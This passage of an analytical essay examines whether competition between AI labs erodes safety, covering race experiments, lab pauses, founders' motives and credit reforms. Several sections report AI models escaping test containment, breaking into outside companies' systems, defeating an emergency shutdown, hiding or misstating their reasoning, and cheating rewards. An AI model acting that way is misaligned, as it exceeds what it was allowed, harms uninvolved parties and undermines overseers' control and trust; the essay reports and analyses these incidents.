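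This is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment. But it concerns what Anthropic would do in future, and GovAI, a research organisation, found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had not lowered any of its existing protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the feared situation, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

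The version of July 2026 contains new promises that depend on Anthropic's position:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- If all its close competitors have strong protections, it will match or exceed them, and delay development if necessary.
- If a close competitor is careless, it promises no delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing.

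Anthropic's promises are therefore weakest when a careless rival is close, which is also when the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the race will be most dangerous.

A lab that insists on safety limits can also lose business without preventing the uses it objects to. In early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models after a dispute over safety limits and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, so it may have negotiated some limits of its own, but critics thought the agreement still allowed a broad range of military uses.

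### An experiment with a simple race

None of these cases shows what a lab would have done if its rivals had behaved differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this question with 338 people recruited online. Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. Whoever got further won 100 points, and tied players split them. Players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points each round, with more for unsafe development.

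Players who won or tied could lose all their points to a setback if they had made unsafe choices. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows how many points a player could expect from making the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
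|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, two players who always stay safe do much better than two who never do. But a single unsafe round is enough for a player to take the whole prize from a rival who always stays safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60%, that one round carries a risk of less than 7% and raises the player's expected total from 59 points to 103.

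Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. Participants chose unsafe development often, and about as often at 90% as at 60%.

The clearest other pattern the researchers found in 2,888 decisions was that players tended to copy their rivals. When a player was level with a rival and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were 1.8 times as high if the rival had played unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

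Being one step ahead was associated with a smaller change, from 50% to about 43%, when both players had just played safe. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis ignores players' first moves (p = 0.113). The estimate also changes sign for players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

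The evidence for copying is stronger, and it fits the labs' fear that one careless developer will make others careless. But copying was sometimes simply the better strategy. At 60%, a player whose rival is always unsafe can expect 27 points from being unsafe too and only 5 from staying safe.

The experiment also gave every player a rival, so it couldn't measure how much care people take when they aren't competing. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while the worst AI accidents would hurt outsiders. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the patterns they found afterwards don't establish cause and effect.

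### Did haste cause the break-ins of 2026?

OpenAI reports in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking abilities in 2026. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards to measure the models' full strength. Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, but they got past the barriers around the test. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so if haste was to blame, the harm it suffered was the kind of hazard externality that models of AI races describe.

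More care might well have prevented the break-in or stopped it sooner. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It has since extended the monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. A lab in a hurry has reason to skip such monitoring, because it could use the same computers to improve its next model. But OpenAI's account suggests that it misjudged which runs were dangerous, and a company with no rivals could have made the same mistake.

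Some failures were also hard to foresee. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that a model it had trained for long tasks misbehaved in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed, and that it had paused access to the model. A lab can't skip a test that nobody has thought of yet, but it has more time to think of one if it waits longer before using a model.

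Anthropic had a similar problem when its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company found the model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it had reached the live internet. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

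Similar failures at four companies could mean that the whole industry was too hurried to secure its tests, or that nobody expected models to be so persistent. The best way to tell would be to find out whether managers refused employees' requests for stronger barriers because of the schedule. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported this happening.

Competition may still have contributed indirectly. Both companies partly blame reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and error by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A model can learn to get the reward by cheating or causing harm. The same method has produced much of the recent progress in AI, so a lab that used less of it would risk falling behind.

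### Pauses and restricted releases

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down after these incidents. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold, and it described "great cost and delays" to its research. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued at the time that its own guardrails made such a pause unnecessary. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan adds that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April onwards.

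OpenAI soon had to pause again. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filters around its restricted training environment, and the company's emergency shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It had tightened its network controls only weeks earlier, so it may have resumed work too soon. But very capable models may also be hard to contain however slowly a company works.

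OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that labs should have to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI adopted stricter rules on 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. Staff can also order a halt that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds.

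The pauses count against the view that labs always put speed first. OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals, and both gave up weeks of training while they were preparing to sell shares. But they did so after embarrassing accidents, when investors and customers had reason to want reassurance. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lose customers. If that is right, the desire for prestige encouraged caution, at least during the pauses.

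The pauses are less informative about how the labs would behave if only one of them stopped. Each company disclosed its pause afterwards, and the two may have overlapped, so neither had to stay idle while watching the other pull ahead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing, which proposals for a joint slowdown also aim to provide.

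Anthropic had shown restraint before the accidents too. In April 2026, it gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had a model as good at hacking. The restriction was probably more than publicity, although some observers suspected exaggeration. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with added safeguards, so it gave up about two months of general sales.

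A restricted release does less to slow research, because the lab can keep using the model itself. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and for generating data. According to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company told Axios that this was one of many exploratory models it never intended to release. Safety was therefore probably not why it kept the model private. A lab that holds back its products can still race, because each internal model helps it build the next.

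### What employees fear now

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some thought the companies could solve these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Researchers also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

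OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. It said it had already delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security.

These employees know things outsiders don't, but they spoke anonymously, and the most worried may have been the most willing to talk. Their fears about executives mostly concern decisions the companies haven't made yet. The models in question were still unreleased, so the report is stronger evidence that the safety problem is unsolved than that competition has already overridden safety.

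Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, doesn't believe the company is currently cutting corners, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, but he fears that competition could push even a careful lab to accept greater risks. Taking more care than rivals may not be enough anyway. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its summer 2026 safety index, a C+. OpenAI got a C, and both got a D+ for existential safety.

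On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that the risk of losing control of AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. This pause will test Anthropic's willingness more than the one in the summer did, because its rivals know about it and can try to win its customers while it lasts. If a careless rival catches up, Anthropic's scaling policy doesn't require it to keep waiting.

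## Is it credit that labs are after, or money, power and fear of rivals?

How long Anthropic will wait while a rival catches up depends partly on why it was hurrying. A lab that wanted esteem for its own sake might relax once people recognised its lead, but a lab that distrusted its rivals would probably keep going as long as they did. Other possible reasons to hurry are profit, rivalry between nations, and prestige as a way to attract investors and staff.

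The people who run a company and work for it can enjoy admiration, but the company itself can't. The incentives of founders, researchers and the company as a whole may therefore differ.

### What OpenAI's founders told one another

The most candid evidence about founders comes from private emails and diary entries that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others in 2015.

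On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that they founded OpenAI in large part to reach AGI before Google and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that he traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for siding with humans over machines.

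OpenAI's founders wanted to be first from the start, but mainly to keep someone else from controlling AGI. In 2016, Musk wrote that competition from DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. By September 2017, Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, had the same fear about Musk. When he asked for initial control of a new for-profit company, saying this would change quickly, they replied that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that his plan could make him the dictator. Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

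There is also evidence that labs are after money. In a 2017 diary entry excerpted by Fortune (2026), Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the same entry, he worried that Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", so he was thinking about control and money together. He and Sutskever also admitted to Musk that the prospect of financial return had influenced their decisions. By the trial, Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion, although he had invested none of his own money, according to Newsday (2026). This was not the founders' plan in 2015, when Altman proposed that researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built.

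The evidence that esteem was a motive is weaker. Altman attributed Musk's later attacks on OpenAI to jealousy of its success (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*), but he was defending himself against Musk when he said so. Brockman and Sutskever recalled Musk saying that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he hated the job. They also told Altman they didn't understand why he cared so much about the title. Both sound like concerns with status, though not with credit for a discovery. People seldom admit to wanting fame, even in private, so the fact that the emails barely mention it doesn't prove much.

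The court didn't settle any of this. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, without ruling on their merits. Each side's lawyers had also chosen the documents that made the other side look worst.

### The belief that a rival will be less careful

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the pessimistic model of a race, calls the founders' kind of reasoning "benevolent preemption". A developer hurries because it believes that its rivals would build AGI less safely. *Strategic Preemption* calls this extra incentive to hurry a "saviour premium".

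Suppose that safe AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other developer. Deployment costs I, and a catastrophe costs each of them D. A developer thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability p and its rival's with probability q. Going first is then better than letting the rival go first by

pV − I + D(p − q)

The last term, the saviour premium, is zero if the developer thinks its rival is equally careful, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. If the developer thinks it is more careful than its rival, a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to hurry.

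For example, let V be 100, I be 10 and D be 1,000, with p at 90% and q at 80%. The expected value is −20 if the developer goes first and −200 if it lets the rival go first. The developer therefore goes first, even though it expects to end up worse off. Taking away all the credit and profit, so that V is zero, wouldn't stop it, because going first would then have an expected value of −110, which is still better than −200. If there were no prize and the rival were equally careful, the developer would wait.

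The argument's weak point is its assumption that the rival will deploy now if the developer doesn't. In the same model, more time for research makes AGI safer, so both would be better off if both waited. Two developers can also each believe they are the more careful one. At least one must be wrong, but the premium gives both a reason to hurry.

The model's author applies the idea to Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei. Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Altman's case fits less well, because his argument about democratic countries getting ahead of authoritarian ones concerns who should hold power rather than whose tests are better.

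If these accounts are sincere, distrust has repeatedly created new competitors. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they distrusted Google. Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in 2021 to start Anthropic (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant*). Musk later started xAI. A new, more careful lab may raise everyone's standards, as Anthropic hopes to do, but it also gives the existing labs one more rival to fear.

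The belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to build AGI for other reasons. In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees, 不懂经 (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both justify their speed by calling competitors more dangerous, while gaining power from a technology they admit is dangerous. That is a reason for suspicion, though people can sincerely hold beliefs that suit them.

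### Rivalry with China

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the argument that racing is in a country's own interest. The argument rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it would let one country dominate the others, it matters greatly which country that is, and a rival is already racing or soon will be. In the paper's example, two countries each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

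Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this argument. They think racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the winner, that AGI might not give the winner complete domination, and that a country can influence whether its opponent races. But the argument has been influential. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and a congressional advisory commission had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first.

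But rivalry with China doesn't explain the race between American labs well. If Altman cared only about keeping AGI out of authoritarian hands, he should be nearly as happy for Anthropic to reach it first as for OpenAI. National rivalry could explain why both companies oppose a slowdown that wouldn't bind China, but it doesn't give either a reason to beat the other to a product launch. Companies can also use the threat of China to argue for their commercial interests. OpenAI, for instance, has warned that restricting its use of copyrighted material would help China win.

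### Why researchers join, stay and leave

Researchers' wish for recognition is easier to measure, because some of them accept lower pay to get it. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied job offers to biologists who had recently finished their doctorates. Companies that let scientists publish might pay less because scientists like publishing, or more because contact with outside science makes the company more productive and it shares the gains. The best candidates also tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which can hide a tradeoff between the two, so Stern compared offers made to the same person. Those that allowed publication paid roughly 20 to 25% less.

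Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, treat this as a trade-off between publishing and pay. Labs face it too, because they can pay researchers less if they let them publish. Suppose a lab employs 2,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, and they would give up as much of their pay to publish as Stern's biologists did. Letting them publish would save the lab $400 million to $500 million a year. At the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion. If publishing its methods cost a company of that size even 0.1% of its value each year, or $852 million, it would do better to pay its researchers more and keep the methods secret. Researchers can therefore care a lot about credit without having much effect on what the company publishes.

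AI researchers have sometimes considered large pay cuts. In early 2016, OpenAI was offering new staff a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. One candidate, who earned about $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to accepting but worried about the drop in pay, and Musk told Brockman to offer more. Pay has since risen, and Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Labs also let these researchers boast about their successes and criticise rivals on social media, which gives them some personal recognition without revealing how the models work.

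The labs seem unsure why people join. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in August that Amodei was worried about employees coming to Anthropic for the wrong reasons, and that interviewers were asking candidates bluntly about money. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale has since made hundreds of its employees millionaires. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why, apparently hoping that those companies will tire of losing people and change.

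It is hard to tell why prominent researchers change labs. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic in the same week (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Either man could have wanted money, better colleagues, a stronger model to work with or a safer company. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) describes a broader movement of professors and students from universities to labs. Universities usually give people more freedom to publish, so that freedom evidently isn't the deciding factor for many of those who move.

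People who leave AI labs and explain why rarely mention credit. Among the eight former employees New York Magazine interviewed, reasons included fear of losing control of AI, objections to military work, and a belief that they could study unemployment better from outside. Most had known about the dangers when they joined, but had come to trust the companies' leaders less. One of them, Jacob Coxon, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later, frightened by what the next models might be able to do. However, the magazine was asking about danger, so it would probably have missed anyone who left over an authorship dispute.

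Competition for staff can push a lab towards caution. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. A lab can gain prestige among researchers by seeming careful, not only by being first to a famous proof.

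### Credit as a way to raise money

Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University and co-author of the Leiden Declaration, thinks labs want mathematical credit mainly to attract investment and survive what he called a "competition to the death", according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*. He spoke in June 2026, as Anthropic and SpaceX were preparing to sell shares.

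Harris has no inside knowledge of the labs' plans, but OpenAI's early emails support him. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". A month later, Musk wrote that he wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months, and that it didn't have to be a great breakthrough as long as talented people noticed. This is unusually direct evidence of a founder setting a deadline to win prestige, which he wanted in order to hire.

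A famous result works well as a signal to investors and job candidates because they can't inspect a lab's unreleased models, and a proof that experts have checked is hard to fake. But such a result sets a lab apart only while its competitors can't do the same, so a lab has reason to be first even if nobody there cares about fame.

Credit can therefore widen the prize gap even if labs want it only for the money it brings. In the earlier example of two labs, suppose that customers alone would split a prize of 1 so that the winner got 60% and the other lab 40%, and each lab would choose a discovery rate of 0.24 a year. If investors and recruits then favour whichever lab made the headlines, the split might become 75/25. Each lab's rate would rise to 0.39, and the expected time to discovery would fall from 2.1 years to 1.3. The labs would hurry just as much if the extra 0.15 were credit they wanted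 for its own sake.

A scientist who wants esteem needs other scientists to recognise that she was first, whereas a lab that wants investment needs investors to know what its model can do. Those investors may not care whether somebody else had the idea first. They also don't always respond as a lab might hope. Anthropic's shares, for example, fell on the day of the Riemann announcement.

### What would tell the motives apart?

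The motives predict different behaviour in at least four situations.

| Situation | A lab that wants esteem for itself | A lab that wants profit | A lab that fears a careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous problem with no market | Tries to solve it first | Tries only if success would bring in money or staff | Mostly ignores it |
| A valuable new method | Publishes it | Keeps it secret | Keeps it secret, but shares ways to make AI safer |
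| A chance to share credit | Resists | Agrees if it costs no business | Agrees |
| Wide recognition as the leader | Can relax until someone challenges it | Keeps extending its lead | Slows down if the lead is large enough |

Labs pursue famous problems with no market, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes, but they may do so to impress investors. If they kept spending on such problems after they no longer needed to raise money, that would be stronger evidence that they want credit. Anthropic had already gone public when Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the company wasn't trying to complete its IPO, though listed companies still care about their share price.

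The labs' secrecy about their methods is the best evidence that they put something else ahead of scientific credit, but it doesn't show whether that is profit or safety. Sutskever's reason for becoming less open was that someone unscrupulous with enough computers could use published work to build unsafe AI, but a company that simply wanted to keep its customers would also have become less open. Labs publish some of their safety research, as they would if they feared careless rivals, but these papers also earn them credit and rarely help a competitor take their business.

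The main evidence on whether labs will share credit is that OpenAI was willing to let Tristan Buckmaster, but not Alpöge, write the Navier–Stokes paper. A lab that wanted all the scientific glory would probably not have offered the paper to an outsider, so the offer fits a desire for commercial prestige better. But one dispute is not enough to establish how labs usually behave.

No frontier lab is known to have slowed down because it had won enough acclaim, though even a lab that wanted only esteem might keep going after a success, because there is always a more famous problem to solve next. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to what we would expect of a lab that feared careless rivals, since the company held back while it was ahead. But it also gained a reputation for responsibility, which helps it hire.

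Outsiders may be unable to separate some of the motives, because before a share sale nearly everything that raises a lab's prestige also raises its valuation. Gan's estimate of how much of the race is due to the contest doesn't help separate them, because it would be the same whether the prize was money, esteem or power.

Wanting power is especially hard to distinguish from fearing what others would do with it, because both lead a developer to build the strongest model it can and keep control of it. If a lab gave up its position to a competitor it considered just as careful, that would suggest it was motivated by fear rather than a desire for power. In 2019, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its own investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety harder to prioritise, but it has never done so.

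## Would changing how credit is given slow the race?

Journals, prize committees and newspapers could probably slow races to prove theorems by changing how they give credit. They would have much less effect on how quickly labs release new AI models, because customers and investors would still reward the leader. A reform has to narrow the gap between the rewards for finishing first and second, and it fails if a lab can get the same reward another way.

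### More time for the runner-up

Under a policy called scoop protection, a journal treats a paper as new even if a rival has just published the same finding. In a 2018 editorial, *The importance of being second*, the staff of PLOS Biology gave authors six months to submit after a rival's paper or preprint (a version posted online before peer review) appeared. They argued that a result is more credible when two groups reach it independently. PLOS's other journals that select papers for novelty have adopted the same rule, according to *The importance of being second – PLOS-wide edition*. Under the terms in PLOS's *Complementary Research*, authors must cite and discuss the rival's paper, and they may get more time if they posted their own preprint during the six months.

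As Marder explained in *Scientific Publishing* (2017), the journal eLife doesn't penalise a paper because a similar one came out a few weeks or months earlier, though reviewers may object to work that repeats much older findings. In January 2023, eLife stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review and began publishing the reviews instead, so this policy now matters mainly when its editors choose which papers to review.

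These policies address an important part of the reward, since most of the citation gap Hill and Stein measured came from differences in which journals published the papers. There is also some experimental evidence that the threat of losing to a rival lowers quality. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), 260 students uncovered tiles on a grid of 25 and guessed which of two colours was more common. Some students earned points for every correct guess. Others competed against the recorded play of an earlier student and got nothing if that student had already guessed correctly.

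Students with a competitor uncovered about 3.7 fewer tiles per grid, and their accuracy fell by seven percentage points. In another version, students had to solve a sum before uncovering each tile, so they could have saved time by working harder. With a competitor, they solved the sums no faster and again looked at less evidence. However, scientists have much more to lose from a wrong answer than these students did.

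In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) simulated scientists who differ in how much data they collect. Larger samples make a study more reliable but take longer, and each generation tends to copy the most successful scientists of the previous one. When the first to publish gets most of the reward, samples shrink. Giving the runner-up a larger reward reduces this effect, and so does raising the fixed cost of starting a study, which most affects scientists who run many small studies.

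In *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, Tiokhin recalls a reviewer who found the simulation's major results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". That criticism is fair, and the simulation is better evidence that the case for scoop protection is coherent than that the policy works. Lab Manager's *How to foster innovation in science* reports that Tiokhin also called the policy no panacea, because scientists investigate fewer questions under it.

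Much depends on the length of the grace period. In the earlier example based on Hill and Stein's model, a scientist has a 90% chance of having a rival, who may have started up to a year before or after her, and the winner takes all the credit. Suppose that a runner-up who finishes within a grace period of w years now gets as much credit as the winner. If w is shorter than the longest possible head start, D, she stops work when

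Q′/Q = r + (g/2D) / S, where S = 1 − g(D − w)/(2D)

| Grace period | Time spent | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 years | 0.52 |
| Six months | 0.9 years | 0.60 |
| More than a year | 2.4 years | 0.91 |

A six-month grace period helps only a little because it mostly moves the deadline. The scientist no longer fears a rival who is one day ahead, but she does fear one who is six months and a day ahead, which is just as likely in this example. Once the grace period is longer than any possible head start, she takes as long as she would with no rival.

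Jacob Corn's laboratory in California benefited from the PLOS rule within a month of its announcement. On 23 February 2018, Corn was about to submit a paper on how some gene-editing molecules set off an immune response when Jin-Soo Kim's group in South Korea published similar results. Corn assumed that his paper would go unpublished until an editor told him about the rule. He submitted it three days later with no new experiments, and PLOS Biology accepted it, as Kim and Corn (2018) recount in *Sometimes you’re the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped*. The rule helped get good work published, but it couldn't have slowed Corn down, because he heard of it only after he had been scooped. A grace period can slow scientists only if they know about it and trust it while they are still deciding when to stop.

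Frontier labs are often only a few months apart, so a six-month grace period could cover many of their contests. But labs can announce results without a journal, as OpenAI did when it announced its Navier–Stokes proof on its own website, and newspapers have no grace period. A lab could also start work after a rival's announcement and claim it had been nearly finished, unless the rule required dated evidence.

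### Joint announcements and embargoes

Rivals who know about each other can agree to publish together. Marder reported that more laboratories were submitting papers to eLife jointly instead of competing. A joint announcement removes most of the difference in reward between the participants, but it slows them down only if they agree to it early enough. Venter and Collins shared the announcement of the human genome, but only after most of the rush was over.

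OpenAI offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognising their priority, according to a statement quoted by Willison. By then both sides had their results, and they distrusted each other too much to agree. A neutral go-between might have helped earlier. If each side had told an academy in confidence which problem it had solved, the academy could have told them that their results were different, and neither would have had to reveal anything to a competitor.

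An embargo delays publicity until independent experts have checked a result. Vale and Hyman, in *Point of View*, divide establishing priority into disclosure, when scientists release a discovery, and validation, when others assess it. A lab that announces a result in a blog post can get most of the publicity from disclosure alone. An embargo makes the lab wait for validation, so it gains less by finishing a few days early.

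Voluntary embargoes favour whoever breaks them. At the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI got the first headlines while DeepMind was waiting for the official graders. Organisers could discourage this by refusing to certify the score of any lab that announces early, though a lab with its own graders might not care. Such a lab could also hint at its result on social media or choose sympathetic reviewers.

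Embarrassment may work better than rules. OpenAI made a mistaken claim about ten Erdős problems in October 2025. In May 2026, it announced a result on another Erdős question, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that mathematicians from several institutions, including Thomas Bloom, who had corrected the earlier claim, had reviewed the proof, and that nine people wrote a companion paper. If this account is right, OpenAI learned that outside checks protect its reputation.

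Lean makes it easier to accept an embargo that lasts until a proof has been checked, because it checks proofs quickly. But in the Navier–Stokes contest, hurry mainly damaged the explanation of the results and the attribution of earlier work, which Lean doesn't check. To prevent this, an embargo would have to last until the researchers had written a readable paper, which can take weeks.

### Sealed letters and digital timestamps

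From 1735, scientists could secure priority without publishing by leaving a sealed letter with the French Academy of Sciences, which recorded the date and kept the letter closed. Pour la Science (2013) counts more than 18,000 such letters by 2012. Few depositors asked to have theirs opened, apparently because nobody had challenged their priority. The Academy's current rules, the *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), describe the purpose as fixing the date of a discovery with certainty without publishing it. A letter gives its author no patent rights.

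Haber and Stornetta (1991) devised an electronic version in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. An author sends only the hash to a timestamping service, so the service never sees the file. The service signs and dates a certificate that also contains information from the previous one. To backdate a document, the service would have to rewrite certificates that other people already hold.

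Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, showed how many authors can share one public record. A time-stamping service combines the hashes of their documents in pairs and keeps pairing the results until a single value remains, which it can print in a newspaper. With a million documents, each author needs to keep only about 20 other hashes to prove that their own was included. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used this kind of system since 1995 and has published its hashes in the New York Times.

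A lab could use the method to claim a result and keep testing the model behind it:

1. When the model first achieves the result, the lab puts the output, the prompts, the agents' logs and a hash of the model itself into one file. It adds some random text so that nobody can guess the contents and confirm the guess.
2. It sends the file's hash to a timestamping service, which publishes the combined value for that day.
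3. It tests the model for three more months and announces nothing.
4. If a rival announces the same result in the second month, the lab opens its file. Anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file existed before the rival's announcement.

This is nearly enough for a theorem, since the file can contain a complete Lean proof. A capability is harder to prove. If the file claims that a model could find unknown flaws in well-protected software, the timestamp proves only that someone had written the claim by that date. The lab would have to keep the original model and let an auditor run it. The auditor could use the hash to confirm that it was the same model, and would need to test it on questions the lab had never seen.

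A timestamp doesn't prove who had an idea. Haber and Stornetta point out that it is evidence only that a document hasn't been backdated, so a thief could stamp a stolen file. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have stamped their verified Euler proof on 22 August, spent several weeks making it readable, and still shown that they had it before OpenAI's agents started. The stamp wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI's models had learned from their drafts. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit suggested in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians demand a record of which agents, training data and prompts OpenAI used, and when. Such a record would be more convincing if OpenAI had stamped it at the time.

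### Would labs rush to the registry instead?

Changing how credit is given would slow the race to some extent. If labs could claim credit by registering a result before releasing it, they could take longer to release it, and labs do much of their safety testing in that period. They would still do the research just as fast, because the reward for reaching a result first would be unchanged.

Some of the French letters were hasty. On 20 July 1869, Louis Pasteur read an Austrian team's new paper on a silkworm disease he had been studying. Six days later, he deposited a hurriedly written letter disputing its conclusions, to avoid any debate over priority. In 1903 and 1904, the physicist René Blondlot published 14 notes in the Academy's journal on N-rays, a supposed new kind of radiation that didn't exist. He deposited sealed letters before publishing four of the notes, and other scientists deposited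 letters on N-rays too.

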